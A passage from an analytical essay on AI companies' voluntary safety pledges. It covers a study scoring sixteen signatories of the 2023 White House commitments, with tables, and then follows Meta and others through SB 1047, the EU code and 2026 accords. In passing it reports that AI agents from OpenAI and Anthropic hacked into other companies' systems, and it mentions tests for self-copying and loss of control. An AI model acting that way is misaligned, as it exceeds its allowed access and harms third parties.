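Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the White House text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company secures the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. They scored 16 companies on every question, giving 480 scores in total.

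Two members of the team separately scored every question using the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had taken the action being scored, and no point if the documents were missing or too vague. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

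The paper calls this substantial agreement, but the companies earned about half of the available points, so two people handing out points at random at that rate would still agree about half the time. The 117 disagreements average roughly seven per company. A gap of two or three points between neighbours in the ranking therefore means little, while a gap of nine, like the one between Meta and Inflection, is stronger evidence of a real difference.

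The table below adds up the points in the paper's detailed results for each company.

| Company | Joined | Points out of 30 | Score | Public reports (out of 7) | Protecting weights (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83.3% | 5 | 2 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80.0% | 7 | 2 |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 76.7% | 6 | 1 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73.3% | 5 | 2 |
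| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 66.7% | 6 | 1 |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 66.7% | 5 | 0 |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 50.0% | 6 | 0 |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50.0% | 4 | 0 |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 | 46.7% | 3 | 3 |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43.3% | 5 | 0 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 36.7% | 3 | 0 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 36.7% | 3 | 0 |
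| Scale AI | September 2023 | 11 | 36.7% | 3 | 0 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 36.7% | 4 | 0 |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13.3% | 1 | 0 |

A few of these totals differ from figures elsewhere in the paper. One paragraph gives Anthropic and Microsoft 83.3 per cent and Google 80.0 per cent, but only the lower figures in the table match the paper's average of 74.4 per cent for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

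The other main discrepancy is in Palantir's score for protecting model weights. The detailed results give it all three points, because it doesn't develop frontier models and so has nothing to protect, but the main text lists it among eleven companies with none. Those points raise the average for that commitment from 16.7 to 22.9 per cent. They also explain most of the difference between the September companies' average in the main text, 42.5 per cent, and the 44.2 per cent that the detailed results produce. Neither correction changes the order of the groups, since the July companies average 69.0 per cent.

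### Low scores and broken promises

Only the sixth commitment, on public reports, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the others in private and score zero on them. Inflection's score of 36.7 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it broke almost two-thirds of its promises.

Wang and colleagues also set aside most of the scope clause, scoring each company on its most prominent model or system whether or not the pledge covered it. For Microsoft, they chose its own Phi-4 rather than one of the far more capable OpenAI models it sold. For Inflection, they chose the model behind a later version of Pi. Neither was close to the industry's best in late 2024, so if "current industry frontier" in the July text means the frontier at any given time, the pledge required no red-teaming or report for either.

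Public reporting is the fairest part of the study, because a company that promises a public report and publishes none has broken its promise, at least for a model that the pledge covers. On the seven questions about reports, the July companies earned 76 per cent of the points and the September companies 61 per cent, a gap of 15 percentage points, compared with about 25 on the whole test. IBM and Nvidia, which had objected to parts of the frontier-risk framing, did as well as Google and Amazon and slightly better than OpenAI. Much of the September companies' apparent weakness therefore lies in areas where they had never promised to report publicly.

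Scores were odd on some of the loosest duties, which applied to every company from the first day. All sixteen companies earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all had joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI got no credit for it because the fund's description covered understanding what AI can do but not its nature, limits or impact. A more lenient scorer could reasonably have given the point.

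### Early signing and Forum membership

Wang and colleagues found that early signatories scored higher and that members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta had joined by May 2024, did too. These findings are almost the same because the Forum's six members are all the July signatories except Inflection. Comparing those six companies therefore cannot separate the effect of signing early from factors associated with membership.

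Inflection is the only company that signed in July and stayed outside the Forum. It scored eleven points, less than Meta and Amazon and below the average for the companies that signed in September, which suggests that signing early was not enough to make a company diligent. Four of those points were automatic, because the study gave full marks for watermarking to any company whose main model made no images or sound. On the other 26 questions, Inflection earned seven points, while the September companies averaged about nine.

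Inflection's score can't settle the matter, because it is only one company and an unusual one. By the cut-off date, the team that signed the pledge had been at Microsoft for nine months. Several of Inflection's points rest on the October 2023 safety policy that team published, including a point for giving its safety team real authority, which only Google also earned. The score therefore partly describes the earlier company, which by the cut-off date existed only in name. The original team might have published much more in 2024 if it had stayed.

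Forum members also automatically received credit on two questions, one about sharing information with other companies and one about belonging to a body that circulates information on risks. Leaving those questions out for every company narrows the gap between members and non-members only from 34 percentage points to 30, so the automatic credit explains little of it. A better explanation is that the members were large companies building advanced models, with plenty to report and the staff to report it. Size alone doesn't explain the high scores, since IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce scored only around 50 per cent. Apple scored far lower, though it had signed just five months before the cut-off.

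The results also fit the prediction that companies that helped write the pledges would do more to keep them. The four companies from the May meeting average 78 per cent. Meta, Amazon and Inflection, whose part in the drafting is unclear, average 57 per cent, and the September companies average 44 per cent. But the four companies from the May meeting were also closest to the most advanced models, so the scores can't show whether that or their part in the drafting explains their higher average.

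### Meta's zero on protecting weights

Meta's practice of giving its models away seems to explain only part of its score of zero. The study judged Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone could download. But the commitment concerns unreleased weights, and Meta had some of those to protect too, even if the scope clause didn't strictly cover them all.

The zero doesn't show that Meta guarded them badly. The scorers found that Meta's submission to the British summit stated an intention to detect insider threats, but they found no evidence that Meta had carried it out. They treated other companies just as strictly. IBM sells its clients services for controlling access and detecting threats. It scored zero because it did not clearly say that it used them for its own models, although it would be surprising if it didn't.

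Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies also have a legitimate reason for silence here, since a detailed account of their defences could help a thief, but still think most could say more. OpenAI described a system that controls who can access its weights, and Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme. Apart from those two and Microsoft, no company earned more than one point for its disclosures on this commitment. Because so many companies were silent, Meta's zero is weak evidence that it signed in bad faith.

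### Work that came before the pledge

A company can earn points for things it would have done anyway. Two of Meta's twenty points are based on web pages from 2022, one about climate research with Carnegie Mellon University and the other about a free course in deep learning. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for outside red-teaming by taking part in a public exercise in August 2023, a month before they signed.

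The pledge allowed companies to carry on with existing work, so a company could score highly even if signing changed little. Suppose one company earns 20 points and would have earned 18 without signing, while another earns 11 and would have earned 5. The pledge added two points to the first company's score and six to the second's.

To estimate the pledge's effect, a researcher would need scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed. King and Lenox had both kinds of data for chemical plants. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories once and scored no other companies. They recommend that companies making future pledges report publicly after about six months on what they did for each promise, partly to show whether they changed anything.

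Companies also earn credit under the rubric for good steps without losing any for bad ones. Meta earned the point on protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents it from detecting some child exploitation. Meta might not have earned the point if the rubric had weighed the encryption against that work.

### Reading motives from the scores

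Leaders' belief in extreme risk predicts these scores poorly. The founders of Inflection and Stability AI both endorsed the statement on extinction, and their companies earned eleven points each, although both founders had left by the cut-off date, which weakens the comparison. Cohere, whose chief executive called talk of an AI takeover absurd, earned thirteen, and Meta earned twenty. A company's resources and closeness to the frontier predict its rank much better.

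The tests most closely tied to frontier risks seem to offer better evidence of conviction. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for every danger on the White House's list, and only they had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Meta fell short on red-teaming partly because the scorers found no evidence that it tested whether models could copy themselves, a danger Yann LeCun would have thought far-fetched.

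Leaders' beliefs about the dangers of AI don't fully explain which companies tested for them. The scorers also found no such test at Amazon or Microsoft, even though two of Microsoft's most senior technologists had endorsed the extinction statement. Google missed the same point because its published tests didn't cover the effects of giving a model tools. OpenAI and Anthropic also had some of the most capable models, which gave them more reason to look for dangerous abilities whatever their leaders believed.

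Adobe's score matches its stated reason for signing more closely than any other company's does. Adobe said it wanted the White House's help in spreading content labels, and it earned all four points for labelling and none for red-teaming. Even here, the score adds little to what Adobe had said and done before it signed.

A study of public documents can't detect undisclosed safety work, which would be better evidence that a company really fears catastrophe. It would also give a high score to a company that is careless in the lab but good at publicity. Wang and colleagues single out for praise a web page where Anthropic lists each of its voluntary commitments beside what it has done to meet it. The page is useful to anyone checking up on the company, but a firm worried about catastrophe and a firm worried about its image would both have good reason to publish one.

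## What the companies did when later pledges and laws asked for more

If a company signs when the goodwill it gains and the embarrassment it avoids outweigh the expected burden of complying, then one that signed the July commitments because they asked little of it should have become harder to persuade as that burden grew. Over the next three years, the seven original signatories had several chances to accept further duties. Meta accepted voluntary promises it could interpret for itself, but it opposed a California safety bill and refused a European code of practice, both of which would have given officials a say in whether it had done enough.

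In the table, "not listed" means only that the company's name is missing from the published list of signatories. The company may have declined to sign, or it may not have been asked.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Framework promised at Seoul in May 2024 | California's SB 1047, 2024 | EU code, summer 2025 | White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
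| Meta | Joined May 2024 | February 2025 | Opposed | Refused | Signed, after drafting it | Not listed |
| Amazon | Joined May 2024 | February 2025 | No known position of its own | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Microsoft | Founder, July 2023 | February 2025 | Proposed changes | Signed | Not listed | Signed |
| Inflection | Never joined | None known | No known position | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
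| OpenAI | Founder, July 2023 | Already had one (December 2023) | Opposed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Founder, July 2023 | Already had one (May 2024) | Proposed changes | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Anthropic | Founder, July 2023 | Already had one (September 2023) | Proposed changes, then gave cautious support | Signed | Signed | Signed |

### The Forum and the Seoul frameworks

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum to work out shared safety practices. They opened it only to companies that built frontier models and showed a strong commitment to making them safe. Amazon and Meta joined ten months later. They might not have qualified at first, because their models trailed GPT-4 in 2023, or they might have preferred to wait.

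Membership is a weak test because it requires little of a large company. Members support joint research, and in 2025 they agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. All seven companies had already promised in July 2023 to found or join a body of this kind, so Amazon and Meta were mostly keeping an earlier promise. Clegg presented membership as part of Meta's work on a safe and open AI ecosystem, and he evidently didn't expect it to interfere with publishing model weights.

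All seven companies made more demanding commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds, which the July 2023 commitments did not require.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had frameworks of this kind when they signed. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft still had to write theirs, and all three did so in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, which was the deadline. Inflection, which no longer built frontier models, appears never to have published one.

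Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it had no way to reduce the danger. It also promised not to release a model that gave attackers significant help until it had reduced the risk, even if the model didn't make an attack possible by itself. Naming conditions for keeping a model private was a real concession, because Meta had built its AI strategy on giving models away.

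The word "uniquely" limits that concession, though. If a competitor's free model already gives attackers the same help, a new Llama with equal abilities would not uniquely enable their attacks, so Meta would not have to stop. Meta also sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results.

The frameworks also show some influence of the companies' beliefs. Microsoft's tracks advanced autonomy, among other abilities, and Amazon's tracks the automation of AI research. Meta accepted the general form of the promise, but its framework has no category for models that escape human control, a danger that Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known scientist, had called preposterous.

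### California's bill

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have turned such promises into law. Its final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut down the models under their control, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The state's attorney general could sue developers that did not comply.

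Meta argued that the bill would discourage open releases by holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. It also complained that the bill relied on safety standards that did not yet exist. The first objection was reasonable, because Meta could not control copies of Llama that people had already downloaded.

The bill would not have covered any model that Meta had released by then. Training the largest Llama of 2024 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the bill's threshold. Meta had signed the July 2023 commitments, which didn't cover its existing models either. Unlike those commitments, the bill might one day have led a court to decide whether Meta had been careful enough.

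Companies that feared powerful AI disagreed about the bill. OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked Congress for licensing the year before, opposed it, arguing that such rules should be federal and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them, including the removal of the attorney general's power to sue before harm had occurred or was imminent. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who had founded xAI and long warned about AI, backed the bill.

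The bill required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Microsoft had promised in 2023 to support similar know-your-customer checks, yet it proposed changes to the bill and did not champion it. Microsoft could defend this by saying that it had always wanted federal rules, which is true of its licensing plan. Amazon took no prominent position of its own, though it belonged to trade associations that fought the bill.

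Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic had endorsed it in advance. Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. That fits a company that objects more to the burden of a safety law than to the idea of one, but it is weak evidence because the law had already passed.

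### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of large models. One way to show compliance is to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta had trained its largest Llama model with nearly four times as many, so here, unlike in California, the duties would have applied to a model that Meta had already released.

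On 18 July Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg, announced that Meta would not sign. He wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back European businesses that wanted to build on advanced models.

Google had similar complaints but signed. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, worried that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic signed and presented the code as consistent with their own approach. Microsoft signed, as Brad Smith had said it probably would once it had read the documents. Amazon also signed, with less public explanation.

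Companies could sign part of the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, leaving out copyright and transparency, and Meta could have done the same if it objected only to those subjects. Meta may have thought the safety chapter too expensive for a company that publishes weights, or it may have objected to the whole European approach, but Kaplan's short statement doesn't make the reason clear.

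The Act still applied to Meta after it refused, so the company would have to prove compliance another way, with less certainty that regulators would accept it. The refusal served partly to send a message, at a time when the Trump administration was attacking European technology rules.

### The accord that Zuckerberg drafted

Meta drafted its next large pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that the accord grew out of a conversation at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft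 to other executives. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Huang gathered support, and that he and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text.

The one-page accord has four layers, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

- controls on what models can do during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking;
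- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports.

The July commitments did not require an audit of a company's controls or give its board any role. But the accord's outside auditor only has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a company with modest controls could pass. The accord also has no penalties or timetable, as Stan noted, and none of its four layers restricts the publication of model weights.

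Meta's signature is therefore poor evidence of how much it would give up for safety. A company that drafts a pledge can limit its demands to what the company is willing to accept. For some of the others, the accord required almost nothing new. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the extinction statement, judged in *AISN #83* that the accord did not appear to go much further than what frontier companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had recently said they would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have.

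The newsletter gave more weight to a promise to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted companies to coordinate the pace of development but had warned that this could break antitrust law unless the government granted a narrow waiver. A lawsuit already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. If the accord works as a waiver, signing it gave those four companies legal protection, a benefit similar to the one Ee and O'Brien saw in the 2023 pledges.

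The signatories gave reasons as general as those given in 2023. Amodei said companies needed to work together so that "we can win safely", and Huang saw "no conflict" between innovation and safety, according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026). Zuckerberg wanted Americans and customers to be confident that the technology works as companies intend.

The threat of new laws may also have mattered. Despite their welcome at the White House, industry leaders were preparing for a Congress under Democratic control, Gold wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (2026). Segerson and Miceli's model predicts that companies will offer more when a law looks more likely. A pledge drafted after a talk with the Speaker about regulation fits that prediction well. The pledge also contains the words "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations",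 quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which a company determined to prevent any law would probably have left out. But a company that expects a law anyway would like it to copy the company's own text.

### Amazon and Microsoft at the lunch

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but neither company signed. It isn't known whether anyone asked them to, and no report describes either man refusing. Neither company seems to have joined later, since the law firm Crowell & Moring still counted six companies in its 26 October note, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

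Zuckerberg may not have thought of Amazon and Microsoft as AI laboratories. In a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), he praised the leaders of "every major American lab" for signing, and the accord is about companies that train and deploy frontier models. But Nvidia signed, and most people know it as a chip maker. Amazon also had a unit devoted to artificial general intelligence. Within three weeks of the lunch, Microsoft's AI chief was telling staff that the company had trained a better model than OpenAI's, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*. If he was right, Microsoft was a frontier developer.

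Bezos may not be a reliable guide to Amazon's intentions, because he no longer ran the company and had his own AI start-up.

Both companies had been asking for safeguards or clearer rules that year. Eleven days before the accord, Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reported that Amazon had called for stricter testing. In July, Smith complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, according to Stan's *Brad Smith* (2026). He was reacting to sudden export controls that affected Anthropic and OpenAI.

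In November Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, wrote that "trust isn't built by making promises about our intentions". Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* reports that he wanted engineers to limit what AI agents can do, for example by giving an agent no more permissions than the person who operates it. His remark is weak evidence of why Amazon was absent from the accord, because he wrote it eight weeks afterwards and Amazon had made many promises about its intentions since 2023.

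Microsoft's absence from the accord is even harder to read as reluctance to accept audits, because it signed a different pledge six weeks later. On 9 November the leaders of six countries and ten AI companies backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, disclose their models' risks, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the evaluations should cover loss of control as well as misuse. The signatories also stressed the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework, according to Haber's Turkish-language *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

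Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call. Amazon, Google and Meta did not, and none of them is known to have given a reason. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs signed even though both have published weights, which makes a promise to shut down a faulty model difficult to keep. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, also signed, so that difficulty may not explain Meta's absence. The call is still open to new signatories, so even in December 2026 a company missing from the list may only have delayed signing.

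### Meta stops publishing its best models

By the time of these pledges, Meta no longer depended on open release as it had in 2023. In July 2025, Zuckerberg said Meta would be more cautious about publishing models, citing the safety concerns that superintelligence would raise. On a call with investors the same day, he also said that some models had become so large that few outsiders could use them, and he wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors.

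Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 and kept its weights private. It was the first model from a new division under Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. In August Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, while Zuckerberg urged the government to lower barriers to open models, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). Meta had moved from publishing its main models to deciding case by case, which the July 2023 commitments had always allowed.

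Meta's interests had changed. It spent more than $70 billion on capital projects in 2025, whereas it had expected to spend at most $30 billion in 2023, so giving the results to competitors cost it much more. In November 2026 Nadella announced that Meta's latest models would be available through Microsoft's Foundry service, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Focuses on Building Complete Enterprise AI Stack* (2026). If those include private models, Meta has joined the companies that earn money by charging for access.

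It is harder to tell whether Meta's view of the risk changed, because a worried company and a commercially minded one would both keep their strongest models private and publish others. The two motives would lead to different decisions about a valuable model that posed no special danger, or a dangerous one that nobody would pay for.

Meta's delay of a Muse model is better evidence than a statement, because a delay loses users and perhaps revenue. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to pace frontier development. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had itself delayed the model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But the example was convenient for his argument that companies could restrain themselves, and only Meta knows how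 long the model would have taken otherwise.

Clegg said in 2023 that existing models were far too weak to justify the alarm. A company could hold that view and still delay a much stronger model in 2026 without contradicting itself. Meta has consistently wanted to make such decisions itself.

In August 2025 Meta also set up a political committee to support California candidates who favoured lighter AI rules, and the next month it launched another for races in other states. It argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American innovation. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections that year. That is a large sum in state politics, but only about 0.03 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

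In the year that Meta drafted a pledge to accept outside auditors, it also spent money to elect people who would regulate it lightly. These actions are consistent if Meta wanted audits to be voluntary, or wanted any compulsory ones to come from the federal government. Meta never asked for strong state laws, which is the only request that would have contradicted its election spending.

### How far later choices reveal earlier motives

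Choices made in 2025 or 2026 are limited evidence of why companies signed in 2023, because circumstances had changed. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Clegg left Meta that year and LeCun followed, so the two men whose doubts made Meta's signature puzzling had no part in the accord. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, which could reasonably have worried someone who was sceptical in 2023. Kaplan's refusal of the European code therefore doesn't show that Clegg would have refused a similar text, and Zuckerberg's accord doesn't show that he privately shared the concerns behind the July commitments.

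Comparing companies at the same date avoids part of this problem. In July 2025 Meta, Google and Microsoft faced the same code, the same regulators and much the same technology, and only Meta refused to sign. Something about Meta must explain its refusal, such as its open models, its new policy chief or its relations with Brussels. The comparison can't separate those causes, but it rules out the idea that the code was too expensive for any large American developer to sign.

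The events of 2024 are closer to the original decision. Meta made the Seoul commitments in May and was fighting California's SB 1047 that summer. Zuckerberg, Clegg and LeCun were still at the company, Biden was still president, and Meta's opinion of the danger can hardly have changed in a few weeks. Both texts dealt with catastrophic harm from future models. But at Seoul Meta promised to judge its models by thresholds it set itself, while under the bill a court could have judged them. The cost explanation predicts that Meta would accept the first arrangement and oppose the second.

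But OpenAI did the same, even though its leaders had endorsed the statement on extinction. Believers and doubters alike seem to have been influenced by how much a promise would require of them, so a company's resistance to SB 1047 doesn't show whether it believed in the risk. Anthropic is the only one of the seven whose position looks much like conviction, and even it gave the bill cautious support only after negotiating changes to what the bill required.
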